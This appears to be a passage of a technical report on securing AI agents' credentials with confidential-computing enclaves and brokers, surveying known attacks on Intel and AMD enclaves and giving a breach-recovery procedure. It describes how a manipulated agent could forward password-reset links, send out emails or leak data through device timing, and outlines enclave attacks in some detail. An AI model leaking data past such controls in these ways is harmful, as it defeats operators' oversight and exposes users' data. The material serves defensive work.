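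A hostile agent in Airlock might still leak information to the host. It can trigger device operations that the host has to handle, and could encode data in their values or timing. It could leak the contents of an email this way, but not the mailbox token, which it never has.

#### Measured costs

No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available when Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock, so they used a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board to approximate one. The board's chip lacks the CCA hardware, so software imitates the separation that CCA would provide. The results are therefore estimates of Airlock's speed on real CCA hardware and can't show how well that hardware would resist an attack.

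Two virtual machines that share memory also need a way to notify each other when a message is ready. The host normally forwards these notifications. In Airlock, the firmware delivers them directly, which reduced the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds over 50,000 trials.

Socket throughput was 51 to 70% lower between the virtual machines than between two processes in the same virtual machine. Even so, the slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the board's 2.5-gigabit network port can carry. The slower link matters more when the agent exchanges large amounts of data with the Airlock virtual machine itself.

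Most file operations took at most 14% longer, but small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long. This might noticeably slow down an agent that runs a database in its virtual machine.

Complete tasks slowed down much less than the socket tests might suggest. Abdollahi and colleagues ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each:

| Part of the task | One enclave | Two enclaves | Change |
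|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 65.9 seconds | 65.2 seconds | −1% |
| Remote tools | 4.3 seconds | 5.5 seconds | +28% |
| Local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | +7% |

The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, which Airlock doesn't slow down. An agent that mainly compiles code or processes files on its own machine would slow down by more than 7%. Run times also vary with the path the agent takes. On disk-heavy tasks, the two-enclave version finished 4% sooner on average, but it also used fewer steps. The researchers didn't check whether the agents' answers were correct.

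Sending a tamper-evident log to an outside service raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because each new secure connection waited about a quarter of a second for its log entry.

The table's baseline is a single enclave, so the 7% is the overhead of adding a second one and doesn't include the overhead of using an enclave at all. Microsoft reports that in tests Intel ran on production hardware in August 2026, confidential virtual machines kept 97 to 99% of the performance of ordinary ones on general computing, 97% on a web server and 86% on a PostgreSQL database.

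#### On other hardware

Moving Airlock to Intel or AMD processors would require cooperation from those companies. AMD processors would be harder to support because each virtual machine has its own memory encryption key, which prevents virtual machines from sharing protected memory.

Operators can get much of the credential protection without shared memory. They can run the agent and the broker in separate confidential virtual machines on current AMD or Intel servers and connect them with TLS over the host's network. The host would see the size and timing of their messages, but neither the host nor the agent could read the broker's memory. This version lacks Airlock's control over the agent's other connections, so if the host gave the agent's virtual machine direct internet access, a manipulated agent could send out customers' emails without going through the broker.

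Another option is to enforce the policy on a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA says its BlueField cards can keep enforcing policy and monitoring traffic after an attacker compromises the host. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a future version of Airlock could keep its policies and credentials on such a card.

### What stays outside every boundary

An outside service has to read the requests it receives. Once the agent sends an email, the mail provider has a copy, and the provider's security determines who else can read it. A manipulated agent can still do whatever the policy permits, such as deleting messages.

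The model may also be an outside service. In Airlock's tests, the agent called GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's API, so every prompt left both virtual machines. Omega avoids this by running the model inside the boundary, which limits the operator to models it can run on its own GPU.

As with any broker, a service's response might contain the real token. Abdollahi and colleagues recommend tokens tied to a key to reduce this risk. An email agent has a further problem, because many services send password-reset links by email. An attacker can request a reset for the company's account at another service and manipulate the agent into forwarding the link. This gives the attacker access to that account without exposing the mailbox token. If only the broker is in an enclave, an attacker with root on the host can read the link directly from the agent's memory.

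The host can still see the timing, size and often the destination of the encrypted traffic. Forough and colleagues warn that these patterns can reveal which tool an agent called, how many rounds a task took and which other agents took part. For example, a sudden exchange of large files with a law firm's server could suggest that a company is preparing a lawsuit or a takeover. Neither Omega nor Airlock disguises the traffic.

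### From parts to production

Many of the parts are ready for use. Azure has offered virtual machines with Intel TDX for production use since February 2026, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026). Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 technology leaders in which 18% said their organisations already used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. Those figures cover every use of confidential computing, most of which probably has nothing to do with agents' credentials.

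Joining the parts into one protected system is harder. In May 2026, Forough and colleagues concluded that there was "no broadly established end-to-end framework" for agents. They compared seven systems on nine security properties, such as keeping memory confidential and preventing changes to tool calls. Omega did best, directly protecting five properties and partially protecting the other four. But these ratings were for Omega's design, and its prototype lacked the privilege levels that much of the design depends on. Most of the other evidence came from systems that protect a single call to a model and don't cover an agent's tools or long-term memory.

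At least one commercial product has appeared since. On 23 June 2026, OPAQUE (2026) announced a platform whose version of MCP runs in an enclave, where it checks tool calls against policy and produces a signed record of each one. The company planned general availability for July. It says major financial institutions and software companies are working with it, but names none of them. Its announcement includes no measurements or explanation of where agents' credentials are stored. NEAR AI's announcement of IronClaw, from before the survey, also includes no measurements. Companies now sell enclaves for agents, but these products are weak evidence that a manipulated agent couldn't get at the credentials.

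Products from different companies also need a common way to prove which agent is running and under what policy. The Confidential Computing Consortium says one of its working groups is developing shared standards for identifying agents by their attested code, configuration and policies.

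## How enclave protection fails

An enclave keeps a credential from the host only while the processor, its firmware and the measured program all work as intended. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways around all three on Intel and AMD servers. Some attacks need only root on the host, while others need either control of the hypervisor or a device plugged into the machine.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker controls | Typical failures |
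|---|---|---|
| Root on the host, but not the hypervisor | The enclave's launch settings, stored files, network traffic and logs | Unmeasured settings, old files accepted as current, secrets in logs |
| The hypervisor | Also when the enclave runs, and what hardware it sees | Side channels, false replies, flaws in the processor's firmware |
| The hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware | Also how the machine sets itself up at start | False attestation, theft of an attestation key |
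| The machine itself | Also the connection between processor and memory | False attestation and theft of keys, even on fully updated machines |

Root access on the orchestrator host doesn't always give an intruder control of the hypervisor. If the host is a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor, and the intruder would have to break into the provider's systems too. If the operator runs confidential virtual machines on its own server, an intruder with root on that server usually controls the hypervisor and may be able to rewrite the motherboard's firmware.

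### Failures without a hardware flaw

WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise users' messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the problems were in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not in the idea of an enclave.

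Meta's enclave loaded environment variables after the hardware had measured it, so a malicious insider could have used a variable to load their own code, and attestation would still have succeeded. Meta now restricts the characters in these variables and rejects dangerous ones.

A flaw in WhatsApp's software let outdated firmware pass as current. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key and names the version in that key's certificate, but WhatsApp's software relied on the version number in the attestation evidence, which an attacker who had compromised old firmware could falsify. The evidence also contained no fresh value from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have impersonated the service indefinitely.

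heise online's *Writing Help* reports that a second audit, by NCC Group, found unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised host could have extracted data. Meta fully fixed 16 of Trail of Bits' 28 findings and partly fixed four, and the other eight were minor.

Accepting an enclave in debug mode is a simpler mistake with worse results. On AMD hardware, debug mode lets the hypervisor use the chip's security processor to decrypt any of the virtual machine's memory.

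Logs can expose a secret without any attack on the enclave. Programs usually send their logs elsewhere for storage, where the enclave's memory encryption doesn't cover them. If a broker logs request headers, as LiteLLM's gateway sometimes did, root on the host may find the API key in the logs. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists a milder case, in which software on users' devices could log sensitive data.

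The measured program can also have ordinary bugs, as in the NEAR AI breach. Trail of Bits recommends testing how each part behaves when another part sends it malicious data, and believes such tests would have caught many of WhatsApp's problems.

### Old files returned as current

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so it has to store anything it needs later, often on the host's disk. It can encrypt these files and add a cryptographic tag that reveals any change. But an attacker with root can save a copy of a file and later replace the newer version with it. The old copy still has a valid tag because the enclave wrote it.

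Suppose a broker allows an agent ten emails a day and stores the count in a file on the host. An attacker who restores the morning's copy of the file *k* times can send 10(*k* + 1) emails. They might also restore an old list of permitted destinations, or a record from before the broker marked a user's one-time approval as used. Starting two copies of the enclave from the same file has a similar effect, since each copy counts only the emails it sends.

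To detect when the host supplies an old version of the stored file, the enclave needs a record of the latest version number somewhere the host can't roll back, such as the key server. The enclave should accept the file only if its version number matches that record. Each important change then requires a message to the key server, and the server must let only one copy of the enclave update the record.

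Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities in the disk encryption of confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common Linux format for encrypted disks. Someone with access to the disks could read and change confidential data.

Rollback attacks can also target memory. CacheWarp let a hypervisor undo recent changes to the memory of a running AMD virtual machine, as Shen and Qin summarise in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). AMD has since issued a fix.

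### What the hypervisor can do

#### False replies

A confidential virtual machine relies on the hypervisor for information about its hardware, including which devices exist and when they send interrupts. In WhatsApp's system, the attestation measurement didn't cover the tables that describe these devices. A malicious hypervisor could have gained access to protected memory by describing a fake device. Meta now uses a bootloader that verifies the tables.

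Other researchers used the same kind of table to run their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. Two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, instead used false interrupts, the signals that make an operating system pause and handle an event. Shen and Qin suggest using AMD's privilege levels to separate software inside the virtual machine, which could limit the damage from both kinds of attack.

#### Side channels

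The hypervisor can't read the enclave's memory directly, but it can observe how long the enclave's operations take, which parts of memory it uses and how much power it draws. If any of these varies with a secret, it forms a side channel that can reveal the secret. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) cites a finding that SEV-SNP left as many as 228 performance counters visible to the hypervisor.

The PowerHooK attack used power readings to recover bytes of AES encryption keys. AMD considers it a new way to exploit known weaknesses. TLS connections often use AES, so an attacker who recovered the key for the enclave's connection to GitHub could decrypt a request and read the token in it. The hypervisor probably has less to measure when a broker copies an API key into a header than when the processor uses a key in thousands of calculations.

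AMD's newer processors can hide performance counters and encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the company doesn't promise to stop every side channel. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places attacks through the controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth outside the company's threat model, although they need only a malicious hypervisor. Google's review of Intel's TDX notes that researchers have bypassed defences against single-stepping, in which the host repeatedly pauses a virtual machine to observe each instruction.

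#### Direct breaks

Some software attacks give the host full access to the enclave's memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's Zen 5 server processors by someone who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but has no physical access. The attack corrupts the table that records which virtual machine each page of memory belongs to.

This let them give an altered program the measurement of an approved one, and it worked every time. They could also switch on debug mode after an enclave had passed attestation, which took an average of 1.59 milliseconds across 1,006 trials. A key server could therefore make every recommended check before releasing a token, and the host could still read the token moments later.

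In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used a malicious hypervisor to achieve the same two results on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Their attacks took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always succeeded. AMD acknowledged the flaws and gave them two entries in the public vulnerability list.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the FABRICKED flaw 5.9 out of 10 and lists firmware updates. The score seems low for a complete loss of protection, though the attacker needs administrative access first. Google Cloud said in its *Security bulletins* in April 2026 that it had already applied a fix and customers didn't need to do anything. Operators that run their own servers have to install the update themselves.

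Intel's TDX had a comparable flaw, which let the host make a virtual machine debuggable while moving it between servers. SecurityWeek reports that Google's review found five vulnerabilities, including this one, and 35 lesser problems. Intel released firmware updates in February and rated the problems high severity (Intel, 2026).

Three more flaws affected AMD processors:

- An administrator could write to the page-ownership table while SEV-SNP was starting. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from a server manufacturer, lists Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 as affected.
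- A hypervisor could corrupt the stack pointer, which helps determine what a program does next, inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates this low to medium.
- An attacker could load malicious microcode, the processor's own low-level instructions. AMD rates this high. After the update, a virtual machine can confirm through attestation that the fix is active.

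AMD has issued updates for all three. Shen and Qin report that AMD's fixes for such flaws also raise the version number that attestation reveals. The operator must then raise the minimum version the key server accepts.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
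|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Equipment cost | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Result on Intel | Reads and writes SGX memory | SGX attestation key | Key for forging SGX and TDX evidence |
| Result on AMD | False SEV-SNP attestation | None reported | Signing keys from a SEV-SNP virtual machine |

Earlier attacks looked much less practical. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone watching the bus could learn which addresses an enclave used. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that equipment for watching the bus is usually estimated to cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

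All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. With key *K*, the processor stores value *x* at address *a* as

*c* = Enc(*K*, *a*, *x*).

Encrypting the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who can't decrypt it can still recognise it when it returns. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. On AMD, they recovered keys from a version of OpenSSL's signing code written specifically to resist timing attacks. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory didn't prevent this, because it hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the bus.

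Researchers using WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses point to the same memory location. The processor then accepts old or misplaced ciphertext because it doesn't check whether the data is current, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so these attacks will probably keep working until operators replace the hardware.

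Intel and AMD don't consider the attacks failures of their products. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying it had stated the limits of this encryption in 2021 and wouldn't issue a vulnerability notice. It suggested an optional integrity mode on recent Xeon processors, which adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no fix.

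### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge attestation evidence on any computer, without running an enclave. The forged evidence contains an approved measurement and the attacker's own public key, so the key server encrypts its secrets to the attacker's key.

An operator can revoke a stolen API key, but an attacker with an attestation key can request every secret that the server releases to the program they are imitating. If the operator replaces those secrets, the attacker can request the new ones. Updating the program doesn't help, because the attacker can put the new measurement in the next piece of evidence. The attacker may also obtain users' passwords, if users' devices encrypt them for a false enclave.

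Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on real software. Their Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", meaning Intel considered its security current. Using the machine's key, they showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract secrets from its configuration. They also ran AI software that passed Intel's and NVIDIA's checks despite having no enclave protection. To pass NVIDIA's check, they used evidence from a different computer's GPU.

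#### Theft by software alone

Shen and Qin extracted the secret used to derive AMD's attestation keys without physical access to the machine. Their attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. It requires root on the host and the ability to replace the motherboard's firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely through the server's management controller.

AMD derives the keys from a root secret *s*₂₅₅ in each chip. In simplified form,

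*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ),

and firmware version *i* gets a key based on *s*ᵢ. An attacker who breaks into old firmware can calculate the secrets of even older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get newer ones. Someone with *s*₂₅₅ can calculate them all, so Shen and Qin could forge evidence for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

AMD replied that it didn't need to act, because the attack begins with a flaw it disclosed in 2021. This isn't very reassuring, since the flawed code is permanently in the chip and the new attack defeats AMD's earlier fix, which relied on verifiers recognising old firmware. A cautious operator would stop releasing secrets to Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report.

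#### Accepting only known machines

The chipmaker's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so a key server can reject evidence from chips that aren't on its list. WhatsApp's system originally lacked this check, so someone who had compromised any SEV-SNP processor could have used it to impersonate the service.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine sign a certificate for its chip's identifier. Checking this certificate added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel hardware. The organisation can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one mainly for cloud providers. None of these schemes helps if an attacker steals the key from a machine it covers.

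### The dispute over physical attacks

Chipmakers hold that an enclave protects against malicious software and that the data centre's operator must protect the hardware. Stronger encryption would reduce performance, which gives them a reason to leave physical attacks to the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as an installed interposer, which would be difficult for an outsider to achieve in a well-guarded data centre.

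Critics object that customers often buy enclaves because they don't trust the machine's owner. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the technology is meant to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself". The owner has physical access and controls the operating system. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. Each participant then has the opportunity to attack their own hardware, and often a financial motive to do so.

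Battering RAM also describes a risk in ordinary data centres. The attack needs only brief access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers believe that dishonest employees, technicians or law enforcement could carry it out, or that someone could tamper with memory modules before delivery.

The critics are right that these attacks undermine a promise such as "even we can't read your API keys" when the company making the promise owns the servers, because it could read the keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. A company that rents its servers from a large cloud provider would need help from the provider's staff, so its promise is more credible. Sakurai's certificates can show which organisation manages the machine, but customers still have to trust that organisation not to attack its own hardware.

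Chipmakers sometimes fix attacks that their guarantees exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another such attack, which requires physical access. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

### When the attacker arrives over the network

Memory-bus attacks can matter even when an intruder breaks into the orchestrator over the internet and can't attach a device to its memory. The intruder could buy an Intel server, extract its attestation key, and use the compromised orchestrator to send forged evidence to the operator's key server. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel chip with an approved measurement, it will send the intruder the credentials. A list of permitted chips blocks this, and is probably the most valuable extra check for an operator who has no other reason to fear physical attacks.

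AWS Nitro Enclaves are less exposed to this particular trick, because an attacker can't buy a Nitro server to take apart.

The risk of a direct attack on the orchestrator's own enclave depends mostly on who runs the hypervisor. An intruder with root in a rented virtual machine can't use FABRICKED or BREAKFAST without also breaking into the cloud provider. On the operator's own server, an intruder with root may already have the access that BREAKFAST needs. These attacks finish in milliseconds, so the operator is unlikely to detect one and revoke the credentials before the intruder copies them. The operator has to install the firmware update beforehand.

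Bugs and configuration errors are a more likely cause of theft than either, because an intruder can exploit them without special hardware or a new processor flaw. The known incidents fit this, although there are too few to prove it. NEAR AI's attacker used a bug in ordinary software, and none of the companies breached in the autumn of 2026 has reported an attack on enclave hardware. Most of those companies kept credentials where an intruder could take them without such an attack.

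## Placing an agent's credentials and recovering from a breach

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that fixes reported bugs. The agent calls Claude through Anthropic's API, pushes changes to GitHub as a GitHub App, opens issues there in the name of the user who started it, and downloads test reports from a supplier's website that has no API. It needs a model-provider API key, the app's private key, the user's OAuth refresh token and a password for the supplier's website. The company runs a credential broker on a second machine that the orchestrator host can't administer.

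### Four credentials

#### The model-provider API key

Anthropic accepts the key itself in a header of every request. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes an alternative, workload identity, which replaces the key with short-lived access tokens. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced its general availability on 17 June. The company should switch to workload identity and delete the key, so that there is no long-lived key to steal.

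The identity should belong to the broker's machine, which gets the tokens and forwards the agent's model calls. The host then sees only prompts, replies and its own login to the broker. If the host had the identity, an attacker with root access there could request tokens at any time. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, these tokens last between one minute and one day, and one hour by default. Each statement of identity normally works only once, so an attacker can't reuse one that the orchestrator has already exchanged for a token.

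An API key left in an environment variable can undo the switch to workload identity, because Anthropic's software libraries look for a key first. A program with both will keep using the key.

If a tool still needs a key, the company can set an expiry date when creating the key and restrict its use to the broker's network address. Restricting it to the orchestrator host's address would be weaker, because an attacker who controls the host could send calls from it.

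OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar scheme that issues no refresh token, so a program has to prove its identity again to renew access.

#### The app's private key

GitHub accepts a statement signed with this key and returns an installation token, which lets the app act on the repositories where someone has installed it. Wilcox notes that GitHub Apps don't support workload identity, so the company can't get rid of the key. The company should upload the key to a key service as soon as GitHub generates it, then delete the downloaded file.

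Wilcox uses Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which returns the value of a "secret" to a program with permission to read it, but only lets programs use a "key" for signing. GitHub's standard JavaScript library used to require the private key itself, but Wilcox contributed a change that lets developers supply a signing function instead.

Only the broker should be able to call the key service, and the broker should write the statement to be signed. If the host could request signatures directly, an attacker on the host could collect signed statements with future dates, which is a risk with any signing device.

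The broker then requests a token for the one repository the agent is working on. Otherwise, GitHub would give the token access to every repository in the installation, with all the app's permissions. In this example, the broker passes the token to the host because the agent's Git program needs it. The token works for an hour, and the host never receives the private key.

#### The user's refresh token

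GitHub accepts a refresh token only in a request for new tokens, and usually requires the app's client secret too. The broker should hold both, along with the eight-hour access token that GitHub returns. It should also forward approved requests to GitHub, so that the host receives only the responses.

GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens* explains that each refresh token works only once, and that using it cancels both the refresh token and the old access token. Tokens copied from an old run are therefore useless if the app has since refreshed the user's access. If a thief uses the current refresh token first, the broker's next refresh will fail, so the company should investigate unexpected failures.

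Expiry is optional, though. Tokens issued before the company turned it on never expire, so someone has to delete them.

#### The website password

The supplier's website accepts the password in a login form and returns a session cookie. A product from 1Password, a password manager company, can keep the password from the model. 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for browser use AI agents* describes how a user's device encrypts the password and sends it to an extension in the agent's browser, and the extension fills in the form. The browser still handles the password in plaintext, so if it runs on the orchestrator host, anyone with root access can read the password.

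The broker should therefore hold the password, log in, and give the cookie to the agent's browser. The host has access to the cookie and the pages, but not the password. Running the whole browser on the broker's machine would keep the cookie from the host too, but it would expose that machine to the web pages the agent opens.

A stolen cookie can be nearly as useful to an attacker as a password while its session lasts. The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, recommend that sessions last no more than 30 days at the lowest security level, but many websites don't have to follow them. The company should ask the supplier for a separate account for the agent that can only download reports.

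### Comparing the placements

The table shows what an attacker with root on the orchestrator host can do under each placement. It assumes that the broker runs on another machine, that nobody on the host can change the broker's rules, and that the enclave's protection holds.

| Placement | Extraction now | Recovery from past runs | Misuse in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host environment variable | Yes | Yes, if a working copy remains on the host or in its records | Yes, limited only by the service |
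| Remote vault read by the host | Yes, everything the host may fetch | Yes, everything the vault will still release to the host | Yes, limited only by the service |
| Separate broker | Only tokens and cookies that reach the host | Only unexpired tokens and cookies in old records | Yes, within the broker's rules |
| Non-exportable key | Not the key, but any tokens obtained with it | Only unexpired tokens in old records | Yes, including signatures for later use |
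| Broker in an enclave | Only tokens and cookies that reach the host | Only unexpired tokens and cookies in old records | Yes, within the broker's rules |

The separate broker and the broker in an enclave have the same entries because root on the orchestrator host cannot access the broker's memory in either case. The enclave matters only when the attacker controls the machine that runs the broker.

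No placement prevents misuse in place, because the attacker can send any request that the orchestrator could.

### A compromise from 09:00 to 15:00

Suppose an attacker gains root on the host at 09:00, and the company removes the attacker at 15:00 but doesn't revoke the credentials until 18:00. In the first placement, all four credentials are in environment variables on the host, along with the app's client secret. In the second, the broker holds them as described above.

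The calculation assumes the following lifetimes:

- The API key, the app's private key and the password work until someone revokes or changes them.
- Installation tokens last one hour and keep working after the company deletes the app's private key.
- The user's refresh token lasts six months and each access token eight hours. Revoking the user's authorisation cancels both.
- The website's sessions last two hours, and changing the password doesn't end them.

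| Credential | On the host | In the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Until 18:00 (9 hours) | Until 15:00 (6 hours) |
| App's private key | Until 19:00 (10 hours) | Until 16:00 (7 hours) |
| User's refresh token | Until 18:00 (9 hours) | Until 15:00 (6 hours) |
| Website password | Until 20:00 (11 hours) | Until 17:00 (8 hours) |

These are worst cases, and they include access through tokens and cookies that the attacker obtains with the original credential. If the private key is on the host, for example, the attacker can copy it and request a last installation token just before 18:00, which works until 19:00. If the key is in the broker, the attacker has to request the last token before 15:00, so it expires by 16:00.

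In every row, the broker saves the three hours between removing the attacker and revoking the credentials. If the company had waited until 09:00 the next day to revoke them, all the times in the first column would be 15 hours later, and the second column would be unchanged.

Small changes to the broker can remove its benefit. If the broker gave the host the user's eight-hour access token instead of forwarding requests, the attacker could use that token until 18:00, the same as if the refresh token had been on the host. On a website with 30-day sessions, a copied cookie could work for a month unless someone ended the session.

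The hours also don't measure how much damage the attacker could do. The broker's rules can limit that damage only while the credentials stay in the broker.

### The order of recovery

The company should carry out these steps from a machine the attacker could not have reached, because someone with root access to the host could watch or block commands sent from that host.

1. Cut off the host's access to the broker, vaults and key services. This stops misuse in place and prevents the attacker from collecting more tokens. The company should also end any sessions the host has already opened, then disconnect the host and copy its disk and memory for investigators. Those copies contain working credentials, so few people should have access to them.

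2. Revoke every credential that the host held or could request, at the service that issued it. This includes the client secret and the host's own login to the broker. For credentials that only the broker holds, the company should check the broker's logs for misuse and replace them if there is any doubt that the broker was secure.

3. Treat stored histories, logs, checkpoints and backups as exposed, and revoke any credentials in them that still work. At Railway, the attacker read histories of finished builds without touching the machines that had run them. The company also has to look for access that the attacker created.

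4. Rebuild the host from source code and packages that predate the attack or that someone has since checked. A backup from 14:00 could restore the attacker's changes. The build system needs the same treatment if the attacker could reach it, since Airbyte's attacker published altered software eight days after the company first shut its service down.

5. Approve new measurements, if the company uses enclaves, from a machine other than the rebuilt host. The company should also remove any measurement that someone added during the attack, and any old release with the flaw that let the attacker in.

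6. Issue new credentials, and only then reconnect the host to the broker.

#### Revoking the four credentials

Anthropic lets administrators disable an API key and later enable it again, so they can act on a suspicion without permanently deleting the key.

Deleting the app's private key takes longer, because GitHub won't delete an app's only key until the owner has generated another. GitHub recommends suspending the app if its credentials may have leaked. Suspension immediately blocks the app's access to an account's resources, but the owner must suspend each installation separately. The company can generate the replacement key on a clean machine and put it in the key service, where nothing should be able to use it until the last step.

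To cancel a refresh token, the user can revoke the app's authorisation in their GitHub settings. This cancels all the associated tokens, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. Anyone with a copy of the refresh token can also report it to GitHub for revocation without logging in, which helps an investigator who finds hundreds of users' tokens in an old log.

Large organisations can revoke many users' credentials at once, but GitHub warns that these bulk actions don't affect installation tokens or deploy keys (SSH keys for a single repository). An administrator who relied on bulk revocation could leave the agent's own token working. For the website, the company has to change the password and end all open sessions.

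Revoking a stolen token isn't enough by itself, because the attacker may have created other ways in. For example, SSH keys created with one type of GitHub access token can keep working after an organisation's owner revokes that token. GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* advises looking for new deploy keys, app authorisations, webhooks (which send event data to an outside address) and machines that run build jobs.

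#### Why new credentials come last

Companies usually replace credentials gradually, so that services keep working while the old and new ones overlap. GitHub allows an app to have up to 25 private keys partly for this reason. Overlap is sensible in routine maintenance, but during a breach it can give an attacker time to copy the replacements.

This may have happened to Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers stole a privileged token in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced credentials on 1 March but missed some that still worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, says the replacement took a few days. It says the attacker could have used a valid token during that time to steal the new credentials.

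On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a related tool so that they pointed to malicious code. The team contained this attack in about three hours. Three days later, the attacker published more malicious software and made Aqua's internal repositories public. Nobody has shown that the attacker stole replacement secrets during the changeover, and the credentials the team missed could alone explain the later access. Revoking everything before issuing replacements would have prevented both problems.

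Recovering this way causes an outage. In the example, the coding agent can't work between the second step and the last, which might take a day or more. Railway's customers faced a similar problem when Cooper told them to replace all their variables immediately, while Railway had paused deployments. They could revoke the old credentials but couldn't deploy programs with the new ones.

A company that can't accept a long outage could prepare a clean replacement host in advance. After a breach, it could revoke the old credentials and move the agent to the new host with new credentials, without waiting to rebuild the old host.

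### Trunk's decision to replace everything

Investigators often can't tell which credentials an attacker took. After Vercel's breach in April 2026, there was no evidence that the attacker had read variables marked "sensitive", and Vercel advised customers to replace the others first. Trunk, which makes tools for software developers, says in *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* that it replaced every API key, token and credential stored as a Vercel variable, including those marked sensitive. It also says it found no unauthorised access in its activity logs.

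A simple way to think about this choice is to compare the cost of replacing a credential, *c*, with the expected loss from leaving it. If *p* is the probability that an attacker has the credential and *D* is the damage they could do with it, replacement is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > *c*.

For example, if replacing a database password takes $200 of an engineer's time and a thief could cause $100,000 of damage, the company should replace it if the chance of theft is above 0.2%. Vercel's findings suggested that theft of the sensitive values was unlikely, but an outside customer could hardly be sure during the investigation that the chance was below 0.2%.

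The first estimate of a breach's scope is often too low. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more accounts when it broadened its search. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it. Customers who waited for the final findings before replacing their credentials would have left possibly stolen ones working all that time.

Replacing every credential was defensible, because Trunk had to decide before it could know whether the attacker had read sensitive values. No one has reported that the attacker did, so some replacements may have been unnecessary. Trunk's clean logs couldn't rule out theft, since an attacker can keep a stolen key for days before using it. Replacing everything also meant Trunk didn't have to rely on variables having been marked correctly.

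In October 2023, attackers stole credentials from Okta, the login provider for Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace every credential exposed in the breach but missed four out of thousands because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. In November, an attacker used those four to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code system.

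The attacker also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the stolen one. This time Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and reinstalled every machine in its global network, even though it believed the attacker's access had been limited. The work occupied much of the technical staff until early January, but a company that replaces only some credentials can misjudge which ones are safe to leave, as Cloudflare did with the four it missed.

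### When an enclave is worth its cost

For the company in the example, a separate broker with narrow, short-lived credentials is a better choice than an enclave. The company owns both machines, trusts its administrators and mainly fears an intruder on the orchestrator host. An enclave would add protection if someone also broke into the broker's machine, but the company can reduce that risk more easily by running little else on that machine and limiting the number of people who administer it.

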